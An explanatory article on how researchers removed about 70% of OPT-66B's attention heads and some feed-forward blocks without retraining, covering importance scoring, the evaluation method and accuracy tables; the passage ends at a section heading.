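# Removing Most Attention Heads from OPT-66B with Little Loss of Few-Shot Accuracy

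## Attention heads, feed-forward blocks and few-shot prompting in OPT-66B

OPT-66B is a language model with 66 billion parameters that Meta AI released in 2022. Its attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and its feed-forward blocks process each word separately. Later in 2022, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* that they could delete about 70% of the attention heads, or about 20% of the feed-forward blocks, with little loss of average accuracy on 14 language tasks. They did not retrain the model after either deletion.

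Six researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon's AWS AI Labs wanted to know whether a large language model needs all of its components for in-context learning, which means doing a task from instructions or solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

### One token's path through a layer

A model of this kind predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Bansal and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with the prompt "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", which the model should continue with "quack". The model has to make that prediction at the position of the last arrow, which by itself contains no information about ducks.

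OPT-66B first turns each token into a vector of 9,216 numbers, called the token's hidden state, which then passes through 64 layers in turn. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream carries information between layers but does no processing of its own.

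Each layer adds to the sum twice. In the notation of Bansal and colleagues:

$$\mathbf{t}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{z}^{\ell} + \mathrm{MHA}^{\ell}(\mathrm{LN}^{\ell}(\mathbf{z}^{\ell}))$$

$$\mathbf{z}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{t}^{(\ell+1)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(\mathbf{t}^{(\ell+1)})$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{\ell}$ holds the hidden states of all tokens as they enter layer $\ell$, one row per token. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each row. MHA is multi-headed attention, comprising all 72 of the layer's heads, and FFN is the feed-forward block.

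A head $h$ has three weight matrices of its own, $\mathbf{W}_q^h$, $\mathbf{W}_k^h$ and $\mathbf{W}_v^h$, each of size 9,216 × 128. If $\mathbf{M}$ is the matrix of normalised hidden states, the head multiplies it by each of the three and then combines the products into its output $A^h$:

$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{W}_q^{h}, \qquad \mathbf{K} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{W}_k^{h}, \qquad \mathbf{V} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{W}_v^{h}$$

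$$A^{h}(\mathbf{M}) = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^{T} / \sqrt{d_h}\right)\mathbf{V}$$

with $d_h = 128$. The product $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{W}_q^h$ gives each token a "query" of 128 numbers, and $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{W}_k^h$ gives each token a "key" of the same length. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key yields a score for that pair. The softmax function $\sigma$ converts each token's row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and a mask removes all tokens further to the right, since a prediction may depend only on the text so far. The head then uses these weights to average the "values" $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{W}_v^h$ of the tokens. Suppose that at the last arrow some head puts nearly all its weight on "ducks". Its output there is then, more or less, a 128-number extract of the hidden state at "ducks".

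To return to the full width of 9,216, the layer sets the outputs of its $H = 72$ heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix $\mathbf{W}_o^{\ell}$. This looks as if it mixes the heads together, but it does not. Elhage and colleagues split the output matrix into one slice per head, here written $\mathbf{W}_o^{\ell,h}$, and show that the result is a plain sum, in which every head contributes its own term:

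$$\mathrm{MHA}^{\ell}(\mathbf{M}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{h}(\mathbf{M})\,\mathbf{W}_o^{\ell,h}$$

Heads in the same layer work independently, so deleting one removes only its term from the sum of their outputs. The effect on later layers is more complicated, because they compute from a hidden state that lacks that term.

The feed-forward block comes next:

$$\mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(\mathbf{M}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}^{\ell}(\mathbf{M})\mathbf{W}_1^{\ell})\,\mathbf{W}_2^{\ell}$$

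The feed-forward block's first matrix expands each hidden state from 9,216 numbers to 36,864, the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix brings the result back to 9,216. The block processes each token position separately. Only the attention heads use the states at preceding positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes for transformers in general.

This division of labour makes the 70% figure surprising. Without any heads, OPT-66B could predict the next token only from the current token and its position in the text. At the last arrow, it would have no access to "ducks" or to the two solved examples before it. The model can use earlier tokens only through its attention heads, and pruning leaves fewer than a third of them.

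### Where the parameters sit

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, lists 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 heads in total. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices and a slice of the output matrix, which together contain 4 × 9,216 × 128 weights, or about 4.7 million. All the heads together contain 21.7 billion. Each feed-forward block has 2 × 9,216 × 36,864 weights, or about 679 million, as many as 144 heads or the entire attention of two layers. Bansal and colleagues count 43.4 billion weights in the 64 blocks, though the exact product is nearer 43.5 billion. Most of the model's small remainder of weights is in the table that assigns each token its starting vector.

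Attention heads make up about a third of the model's weights, so removing 70% of the heads removes only about 23% of the model. This takes out about 3,230 heads, leaving about 1,380, and removes 15.2 billion of the heads' 21.7 billion weights. Bansal and colleagues report 15.7 billion, as does the plain-language article on Amazon Science, the company's research site, that accompanied their presentation at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. However, their own parameter count gives 15.2 billion. For 20% of the feed-forward blocks, they report 8.5 billion weights, but the multiplication gives 8.7 billion.

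### Prompts with and without examples

The "shot" terminology comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window. Bansal and colleagues tested OPT-66B with zero, one and five examples.

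For a task about animal sounds, a zero-shot prompt could read "Give the sound this animal makes. ducks →". The one-shot version inserts "dogs → bark" before "ducks →", and the five-shot version inserts five such pairs. Only the prompt changes between the three versions, not the model.

Solved examples in a prompt can show the model what the task is, and they can also supply part of the answer. The example "dogs → bark" shows the task, but the fact that ducks quack has to come from the model's training. Bansal and colleagues contrast this with a translation prompt in which "I like dogs" is paired with "ich mag Hunde" and the model has to translate "I like ducks". There, the model can reuse "ich mag" from the prompt.

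### How a multiple-choice question gets its score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a model trained only to continue text often does not reply in a tidy question-and-answer format, so evaluators commonly compare the probabilities it assigns to given answers instead of asking it to write one. Bansal and colleagues used a modified version of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI that works this way.

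Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the procedure as developers of the harness. The program appends an answer option $y$ to the prompt $x$ and runs the model over the combined text. At every position the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so the program can look up the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. It adds their logarithms:

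$$\log P(y|x) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_m$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_i$ is the probability of its $i$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. After doing this for every option, the program records the one with the highest total as the model's choice. If the options for the ducks are "quack", "moo" and "roar", the model gets the point whenever "quack" comes out ahead of the other two. All three may be improbable, and the model, left to write freely, might have continued with something else entirely.

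A sum of logarithms favours short answers, because each further token makes the total more negative. A one-token answer with probability 0.2 has a total of −1.61, while a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total of −2.08, so the short answer wins. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the result, because the long answer then scores −0.69. According to EleutherAI's technical note *multiple choice normalization*, the harness reports accuracy both from the raw totals and from totals divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The GPT-3 paper divided by the number of tokens on most tasks. These choices can change which option wins, and therefore a model's measured accuracy, even when its weights stay the same. The basic method is still in use, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) relies on the harness to compute the log-likelihood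 of every option.

The 14 tasks are the ones Meta used to test OPT, minus two. Three are sets of exam-style questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA) and three are sets of commonsense problems (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande). The other eight (BoolQ, CB, COPA, MultiRC, ReCoRD, RTE, WiC and WSC) belong to SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

### Why OPT-66B

In 2022, outsiders could query GPT-3 through a paid interface but could not obtain its weights, which they would have needed to remove attention heads. Zhang and colleagues built OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers) as an open counterpart. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, roughly match the GPT-3 family in size and performance, and largely copy its architecture and training settings. Meta openly released the models with up to 66 billion parameters and gave researchers access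 to the largest on request.

Bansal and colleagues picked OPT-66B because it was then the largest publicly available model that was both dense (every weight takes part in processing every token) and decoder-only (it generates text from left to right, as GPT-3 does). It is an approximate stand-in for GPT-3. In Meta's own tests, the OPT models largely tracked GPT-3's average zero-shot scores but lagged somewhat when the prompt contained examples, with large differences from task to task. OPT-66B is a pretrained model without the later instruction-following training that chat systems receive.

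### Earlier removals in small models

Two papers from 2019 had already shown that trained models can work without many of their heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English–French translation model and BERT, a text-analysis model from Google whose base version has 144 heads. They switched off single heads in the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and translations scored better without half of those 8. When they removed heads cumulatively, they could take out 20% in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell sharply, and up to 60% when BERT only classified the sentiment of sentences. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian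 model. This lowered its score by 0.15 points from about 30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. But they kept training the encoder while they removed heads, so the remaining heads could adapt, and some took over functions of the removed ones.

Bansal and colleagues studied a larger model, with 4,608 heads, 32 times as many as BERT's base version. The bigger difference was that OPT-66B performed all 14 tasks from the prompt alone, without being trained on them. Each of the 2019 models had been trained on a single task, and a task that narrow may leave many heads unused. Michel and colleagues had also concluded that performance collapses when most heads are removed, but Bansal and colleagues removed most of OPT-66B's heads without causing a collapse, and did no further training afterward. The increase from 40% to 70% does not measure how redundancy grows with size, because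 the type of model, the tasks and the standard for an acceptable loss also changed.

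## How heads were scored and removed

The number of ways to pick 3,225 heads out of 4,608 has more than 1,200 digits, so Bansal and colleagues could not search for the best set to delete. They gave every head an importance score and deleted the lowest-scoring heads first. How many heads they could delete therefore depended partly on how well the score predicted the effect of a deletion.

### The gradient score

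Bansal and colleagues took their score from earlier pruning work, including that of Michel and colleagues. It starts from the model's loss on a question with a known answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{y}|\mathbf{x}) = -\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{j=1}^{T_y}\log p(y_j|\mathbf{x}, y_{1:j-1})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the prompt, $\mathbf{y}$ is the correct answer and $T_y$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

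Now suppose that a gate $g$ multiplies the output of head $h$. The head works normally at $g = 1$ and contributes nothing at $g = 0$. (Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, write the score in terms of such a gate.) Deleting the head changes the loss from $\mathcal{L}(g{=}0)$'s starting point, $\mathcal{L}(g{=}1)$, to $\mathcal{L}(g{=}0)$. An exact measurement of that change requires a run of the model without the head. The slope of the loss at $g = 1$ gives an estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line between the two points:

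$$\mathcal{L}(g{=}0) - \mathcal{L}(g{=}1) \approx -\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg}\right|_{g=1}$$

Since the gated output is $gA^h$, the chain rule turns the slope into a dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output:

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg}\right|_{g=1} = A^h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^h}$$

The importance score is the size of this product, without its sign, averaged over the examples in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

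$$\mathrm{IS}_h(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}\left|A^h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{y}|\mathbf{x})}{\partial A^h}\right|$$

If a head's output had two numbers instead of 128, say (2, −1), and the gradient were (0.1, 0.3), the dot product would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Deleting the head would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.1, and its score would be 0.1. For a one-token answer with probability 0.50, that rise would lower the probability to about 0.45. If the gradient were (−0.1, −0.3), deleting the head would lower the loss by an estimated 0.1, but the score would still be 0.1, so the procedure would be as likely to keep this harmful head as the helpful one.

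A single forward and backward pass over the data is enough to score all 4,608 heads. The forward pass, in which the model reads the text, produces the output of every head. The backward pass, the same calculation that supplies gradients in training, produces the gradients for all of those outputs. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so scoring all the heads takes about as much as three forward passes. Scoring the heads by deleting them one at a time would take 4,608 evaluations for each task and prompt type, or 193,536 across the 14 tasks and three prompt types.

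The code that Amazon published with the paper adds some details that affect the ranking. It takes the absolute value of a head's dot product at each token position before summing. If the dot product is +0.1 at one position and −0.1 at another, the two cancel in the slope for the whole head, but the code adds 0.2 to the head's total. The code then divides totals in the first 63 layers by the number of tokens in the text, and totals in the last layer by the number of answer tokens, because only those positions can affect the loss there. With a two-token answer at the end of a 200-token text, this makes last-layer scores about 100 times larger relative to the rest. The last layer has only 72 heads (1.6% of the total), so the effect on the overall ranking is limited.

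A more serious problem is that the loss depends only on the correct answer, whereas accuracy depends on how that answer compares with the other options. Suppose a head raises the probabilities of "quack", "moo" and "roar" by the same factor because it signals that an animal sound comes next. Deleting it would increase the loss but leave the model's answer unchanged. Conversely, a small change in loss can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. For WSC, a yes-or-no task about what a pronoun refers to, the code keeps only training examples whose correct answer is "yes", so the scores measure how much each head affects the probability of "yes".

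### Scoring feed-forward blocks by deletion

OPT-66B has only 64 feed-forward blocks, so Bansal and colleagues could delete each one in turn and measure the accuracy of what was left. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the block's oracle importance score:

$$\text{oracle score} = \text{accuracy with the block} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

If accuracy falls from 70% to 68% without the block, the block's score is 2 points. If accuracy rises to 71%, the score is −1 point, and the block is among the first removed.

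This score improves on the gradient score because it measures accuracy itself and involves no straight-line approximation. Bansal and colleagues judged it infeasible for the heads of OPT-66B, so they had no deletion scores to check the gradient estimates against. Amazon's code includes an option for deleting single heads, but according to a comment beside it, the option is only for OPT-125M, the smallest model in the family.

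The important heads are mostly in the intermediate layers, both on average and for individual tasks, while the important feed-forward blocks are mostly in layer 31 and above. With zero or one solved example in the prompt, deleting any single block from layers 1 to 30 left accuracy about the same or better on the vast majority of tasks. With five examples, some early blocks also mattered for most tasks. The effect of deleting a later block varied widely. On WSC and on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, it could raise or lower accuracy by up to 20 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that harder tasks, such as MultiRC with its long texts, may depend on particular blocks, but they did not test this.

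### The removal procedure

For each task and prompt type, Bansal and colleagues ranked all 4,608 heads by score. They removed the lowest-scoring heads first, 10% of the total at a time, and measured accuracy after each step until 90% were gone. Removing heads one at a time would have taken a lot of compute because it required so many more evaluations.

The sort ranks heads across the whole model, with no quota for each layer, so one layer can lose far more heads than another. Amazon's code rounds down, so it removes 460 heads in the first step and 3,225 by the 70% mark. At 20%, it removes 12 of the 64 feed-forward blocks.

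Bansal and colleagues scored the heads in the intact model. They did not recalculate the scores as they removed heads, and they did not retrain the remaining weights. They ranked the heads separately for each task and prompt type. For each prompt type, the average accuracy with 70% of heads removed therefore covers 14 differently pruned versions of OPT-66B rather than one smaller model that performs all the tasks.

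Removing a head meant replacing its output with zeros. Its query, key and value matrices and its slice of the output matrix then have no effect, so all of these weights could be deleted. In the experiments, the code kept the weights in memory and multiplied the heads' outputs by a mask of ones and zeros. This gives the same accuracy as deleting the weights, but these runs do not show how much faster the smaller model would be.

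### Zero or average output

Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, including any part that is the same for every input. Suppose one of a head's output numbers is 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 on three inputs. Later layers have adapted during training to a value near 5, so setting the number to zero shifts it by about 5 from what they normally receive. Mean ablation replaces it with its average, 5.0, which shifts it by at most 0.1 and removes only the part that depends on the input.

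The two methods can rank heads differently. Suppose the head in the earlier example, with output (2, −1) and gradient (0.1, 0.3), has an average output of (1.8, −0.8). Replacing the output with this average changes it by (−0.2, 0.2), so the estimated change in loss is −0.02 + 0.06 = 0.04. Replacing the output with zeros gives an estimate of 0.1.

Bansal and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, and their importance score is implicitly based on the same change. Zero ablation can make a head look necessary when the model depends only on the constant part of its output. Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, might therefore have let them remove more heads, although a smaller change in output does not guarantee a smaller change in accuracy. It would also have saved nearly as many weights. The heads' contributions are added together, so one constant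 vector of 9,216 numbers per layer could replace the averages of all the heads removed there.

### Heads that depend on one another

Both scores measure the effect of changing one component while all the others stay in place. This can fail badly when two heads do the same job. Suppose the model depends on a quantity equal to min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the contributions of two heads and both equal 1. A small change in *a* has no effect because the sum stays above 1, so that head's gradient score is zero. Deleting the head also has no effect, because *b* alone still gives 1, so its oracle score is zero too. The same holds for the other head. Both heads go to the bottom of the ranking, the procedure deletes both, and the quantity drops to 0.

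Single-head scores can also be too high. If the quantity is *a* × *b*, with each factor supplied by one head, deleting either head makes the product zero, so both receive high scores. Once one is deleted, the other does nothing and could be removed with no further loss, but it would still rank high in a ranking based on the intact model and so would be kept.

Recalculating the scores after each deletion would help in both cases. Once *a* is gone from the first example, deleting *b* reduces performance by the full 1, which a new oracle score would show. According to Li and colleagues, Michel and colleagues' method recalculates the scores each time it has removed a certain number of heads. Bansal and colleagues did not do this, though it would have taken fairly little compute. Rescoring after every 10% of heads removed would have required eight more gradient runs per task and prompt type.

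Li and colleagues treat the problem as choosing a whole set. The user fixes the number of heads to keep, $K$, and the method learns a weight $w_h$ for every head by gradient descent. At each training step it adds random noise $n_h$ to the weights and makes $K$ soft selections in a row:

$$r_h^{(1)} = w_h + n_h, \qquad g_h^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(r_h^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_{h'}\exp(r_{h'}^{(k)}/\tau)}, \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\left(1 - g_h^{(k)}\right)$$

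The gate on head $h$ is the sum of its $K$ values $g_h^{(k)}$. The last formula makes the method unlikely to select the same head twice. If a head receives 0.9 in one round, the method adds log 0.1, or about −2.3, to its value for the next. The temperature $\tau$ falls during training, which pushes the gates towards 0 or 1. Because all the gates act on the model together, the gradient for one head depends on the current state of the others. In the min(1, *a* + *b*) example with $K = 1$, the two gates always add up to 1, and the method ends up keeping one of the two heads.

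They tested this on a German–English translation model with 72 heads and on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With more than 90% of its heads removed, BERT scored about 80%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. They conclude that Michel and colleagues' approach "significantly underestimates" how many heads can be removed.

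That figure does not apply to OPT-66B, because this BERT, like the 2019 models, had been trained on a single task. Li and colleagues also found that methods that train the model while selecting heads do better than methods that select heads afterwards. The version of their method closest to the OPT-66B case freezes the model's weights and learns only the gates. It also outperformed Michel and colleagues' ranking, especially when few heads remained.

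Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, applied learned gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze the model and fitted a gate between 0 and 1 for every head by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y|x; G) \; - \; \lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\mathrm{logit}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where $G$ contains all the gates. The first term rewards good predictions. The second, which they clipped to keep it weak, pushes every gate up when $\lambda$ is positive and down when it is negative. They fitted the gates once with $\lambda = 0$, and from that starting point once in each direction. A head that stays on despite the downward push is "facilitating", and one that stays off despite the upward push is "interfering". If the gate simply follows the push, the head is "irrelevant" to the task.

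The share of heads with an irrelevance score of at least 0.5 was 63.0% on syntax questions, 64.6% on commonsense questions, and only 39.0% on mathematical problems, which require several steps of reasoning. How many heads a model can lose therefore depends heavily on the task. Most of the 14 tasks in the OPT-66B experiment are closer to the commonsense questions than to the mathematical problems.

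Nam and colleagues repeated every fit from ten random starting points, and heads often changed roles between fits. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. At most 1.5% of the heads in any model were facilitating in all ten fits on syntax questions, compared with between 18.3% and 38.3% on mathematics. They attribute this to a model having several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. The same would happen in the min(1, *a* + *b*) example, where one fit could keep *a* and drop *b* while another did the reverse. It may also be true of OPT-66B. If so, the 1,383 heads left after 70% are removed are one of several sufficient sets, and a head outside that set is not necessarily useless.

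A greedy ranking can understate, but not overstate, how many heads are removable. If the model still reaches a given accuracy without 3,225 particular heads, then at least 3,225 can be removed at that accuracy, and a better method could only match or raise that number. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Li and colleagues, and note that optimal pruning was not their aim. Results on BERT cannot show how large the shortfall is in OPT-66B. Learned gates also use labelled examples more heavily, so part of their advantage may come from adapting the model to the task rather than from finding unneeded heads.

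### Scoring data and test data

Amazon's code shows that, for all 14 tasks, Bansal and colleagues scored the heads on different questions from those they used to measure accuracy. Using the same questions would have made the 70% figure suspect, because the ranking could have fitted those particular questions. The code scores heads on up to 2,500 examples from a task's training split, which also supplies the solved examples in the prompts. It measures accuracy on the test split if the task has one with usable answers, as ARC and OpenBookQA do, and otherwise on the validation split.

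The head-removal result therefore holds for new questions, but only from the same task. The pruned model is also not purely zero-shot or few-shot, because up to 2,500 labelled examples influenced which heads it kept, even though its prompt contains at most five.

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is an exception because it has only a validation split in the code, which serves for both scoring and testing. Bansal and colleagues used it as an extra task to check whether a ranking averaged over the other 14 tasks carries over to a new one. Using the same split twice gives LAMBADA's own ranking an unfair advantage over the averaged ranking, which may explain part of the gap between them.

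The feed-forward blocks have the same problem on all 14 tasks. According to the instructions that accompany the code, the oracle scores come from ordinary evaluation runs on the same questions later used to measure accuracy after pruning. Suppose deleting any one block truly lowered accuracy by 1 point, with a measurement error of about 2 points either way. The 12 blocks with the lowest scores would then be mostly those whose errors made them look less useful than they were. Some of that error would recur when the pruned model was tested on the same questions, making it look more accurate. The 20% figure for feed-forward blocks is therefore probably somewhat too high. This bias favours the blocks, so it cannot explain why OPT-66B could lose so many more heads than blocks.

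## How accuracy changed as heads and feed-forward blocks were removed

Bansal and colleagues measured OPT-66B's accuracy on 14 tasks, with three prompt types and ten levels of head removal from 0% to 90%, for a total of 420 evaluations. Their main result is an average over the tasks that weights each task equally, regardless of its number of questions. This average hardly changed until 60% of the heads were gone. At 70%, it was 4 to 7 percentage points below the intact model's average.

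### What the tasks ask

ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA consist of multiple-choice school science questions. Among the commonsense tasks, HellaSwag requires choosing which ending fits a description of an activity, PIQA which of two solutions achieves a practical goal, and Winogrande which of two nouns or names belongs in a gap.

The eight SuperGLUE tasks are more varied. In COPA, the model picks which of two statements is the cause or effect of an event. In BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, in WiC it judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in WSC it judges whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. In RTE it judges whether a text supports a statement, and CB is similar but allows "Neither" as well as "True" and "False". ReCoRD and MultiRC use longer passages. In ReCoRD the model picks which name from the passage completes a sentence, and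 in MultiRC it judges whether each of several proposed answers to a question is correct.

For most tasks, the testing program compares the probabilities of the answer options. For Winogrande, *llm interpret*, the Amazon code that accompanies the paper, instead puts each candidate into the gap and compares the probabilities of the words that follow. In "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the ___ was too tall", for example, it computes the probability of "was too tall" after "the jug" and again after "the cupboard", and chooses the candidate that makes those words more likely. Because it scores the same words both times, the preference for short answers cannot affect the result.

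### Removing attention heads

The published averages for heads alone, in per cent and rounded to whole numbers, are:

| Heads removed | Zero-shot | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 10% | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 20% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 30% | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 40% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 50% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 60% | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70% | 53 | 50 | 53 |

Because these numbers are rounded, a difference between two of them can be off by up to 1 point. With up to 50% of the heads removed, each average is at most 1 point below the intact model's. At 60%, the loss is 1 or 2 points. Removing the next 461 heads lowers the average by a further 3 points with no solved examples in the prompt, 6 points with one and 4 points with five.

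Bansal and colleagues put the turning point at about 70% of heads removed and call performance up to that point "nearly intact". Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers* goes further, saying that a significant portion of the model could be removed "without affecting performance". Average accuracy fits that description at 60%, but not at 70%. Cutting 60% still removes 2,764 heads, which contain 13.0 billion weights, about a fifth of the model.

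Solved examples helped the intact model only slightly. Its average accuracy was 57% with no examples or one, and 59% with five. With 70% of the heads removed, the average was 53% with no examples or five, and 50% with one. The removed heads may include some that the model needs in order to use examples, but the intact model's 2-point gain with five examples is too small to settle this, since the averages are rounded.

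On most individual tasks, as on average, accuracy held up until a large share of the heads was removed. On WSC and CB, however, accuracy without solved examples was higher after 70% of the heads were removed than before. The ranking was not designed to find heads whose removal helps, because the importance score ignores the direction of a head's effect. The gain does not necessarily mean that the smaller model understood the questions better, since a general shift from "yes" to "no" can also raise the score on a yes-or-no task.

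Because WSC and CB improved, the drop in the zero-shot average understates the loss on the other 12 tasks. A 4-point drop in the average is 56 points summed over all 14 tasks, so those 12 must have lost at least 56 points in total, or about 4.7 points each on average.

Bansal and colleagues also report low accuracy on MultiRC, both for the full model and after pruning. A likely reason is that Amazon's code gives credit for a question only if the model judges every answer option correctly. Each question has several options, and one or more of them can be correct, according to CogComp, the University of Pennsylvania group that hosts the dataset. If a question has five options and the model judges each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right only about 17% of the time ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$).

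### Removing feed-forward blocks

OPT-66B tolerates far less removal among its feed-forward blocks than among its heads. With half the heads gone, average accuracy was still 57% or 58%. With half the blocks gone, it was between 35% and 38%:

| Blocks removed | Number of blocks | Zero-shot | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 10% | 6 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| 20% | 12 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
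| 30% | 19 | 46 | 41 | 48 |
| 40% | 25 | 40 | 35 | 42 |
| 50% | 32 | 36 | 35 | 38 |

With no solved examples in the prompt, removing 20% of the feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by 1 point, while removing 30% lowered it by 11 points. Bansal and colleagues therefore put the limit at about 20% for zero-shot prompts. They put it at about 10% for one-shot and five-shot prompts.

The lower limit for blocks is clear with one-shot prompts, where accuracy fell from 58% to 48% when the number of blocks removed rose from 6 to 12. It is less clear with five-shot prompts, where removing 20% of the blocks lowered accuracy by 3 points compared with the intact model. Removing 70% of the heads lowered it by 6 points, a loss that Bansal and colleagues accepted. If the largest acceptable loss were 3 points throughout, the limit for heads would be 60% with all three prompt types, and the limit for blocks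 would be 10% with one-shot prompts and 20% with zero-shot and five-shot prompts.

With one or five examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose by 1 point after the first six blocks were removed. Some blocks may make the model worse at these tasks. But the blocks were ranked using test questions, which would produce a small apparent gain even if no block were harmful.

Tasks varied more in how they responded to removing feed-forward blocks than to removing heads. Zero-shot accuracy on PIQA, Winogrande and RTE did not change even with 30% of the blocks (about 13 billion weights) removed. Average accuracy over all 14 tasks fell by 11 points at that level, so the other 11 tasks lost an average of about 14 points.

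Accuracy on WSC and MultiRC was the least stable, changing by up to 20 points when a single block was deleted. On MultiRC, all-or-nothing marking can turn a small change in the model's judgements into a large change in its score. In the example with five options, raising the accuracy of single judgements from 70% to 80% would raise the score for whole questions from 17% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues had already seen "highly erratic behavior" on some tasks when they tested the intact OPT models.

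This instability also affects the averages. A 20-point swing on one task moves the average over 14 tasks by 1.4 points, about as much as removing 60% of the heads lowers it. Differences of 1 or 2 points between neighbouring rows of the tables are therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

### Removing both together

Heads and feed-forward blocks might compensate for each other, so a model that stays accurate after losing either some heads or some blocks might fail after losing both. To test this, Bansal and colleagues combined seven levels of head removal (10% to 70%) with five levels of block removal (10% to 50%), for 35 evaluations per task and prompt type.

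The researchers highlight a different combination of removals for each prompt type: 70% of attention heads and 20% of feed-forward blocks for zero-shot prompts, 70% and 10% for one-shot, and 60% and 20% for five-shot. The table also shows one-shot and five-shot results for the zero-shot combination.

| Prompt | Heads removed | Blocks removed | Share of all weights | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
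|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70% | 20% | 35% | 57 → 52 | 5 |
| One-shot | 70% | 10% | 29% | 57 → 51 | 6 |
| One-shot | 70% | 20% | 35% | 57 → 44 | 13 |
| Five-shot | 60% | 20% | 32% | 59 → 55 | 4 |
| Five-shot | 70% | 20% | 35% | 59 → 46 | 13 |

The zero-shot combination removes 3,225 attention heads, which hold 15.2 billion weights, and 12 feed-forward blocks, which hold 8.2 billion. That is 23.4 billion weights, or about 35% of the model's 66 billion (37% by the weight counts that Bansal and colleagues report). Without retraining, this deletion lowered average accuracy by 5 points on zero-shot prompts and by 13 points on prompts with one or five solved examples.

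If heads and feed-forward blocks did not affect one another, removing both would lower accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses. This holds for the zero-shot combination, where accuracy fell by 4 points with only the heads removed, 1 point with only the blocks removed, and 5 points with both removed. It also holds for one-shot prompts with 70% of heads and 10% of blocks removed. Removing only the heads lowered accuracy by 7 points, removing only the blocks raised it by 1, and removing both lowered it by 6.

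With five examples in the prompt, the separate effects of removing heads and feed-forward blocks no longer add up to the combined effect once 70% of the heads are gone. Removing 10% of the blocks raised accuracy by 1 point in the intact model and from 57% to 59% in a model missing 60% of its heads, but lowered it from 53% to 49% in a model missing 70%. The model seems to have had some spare capacity with 60% of its heads removed, which was gone by 70%.

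Differences in the rankings could explain part of this drop. According to the caption of the published results, the removal of heads alone used each task's own importance scores, while joint removal used scores averaged over all the tasks. A shared ranking fits any single task less well, so switching to it could lower accuracy by itself. However, the sample command for joint removal in Amazon's code uses the task's own rankings, so the rankings may not have differed.

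### Why the percentages for heads and blocks are not comparable

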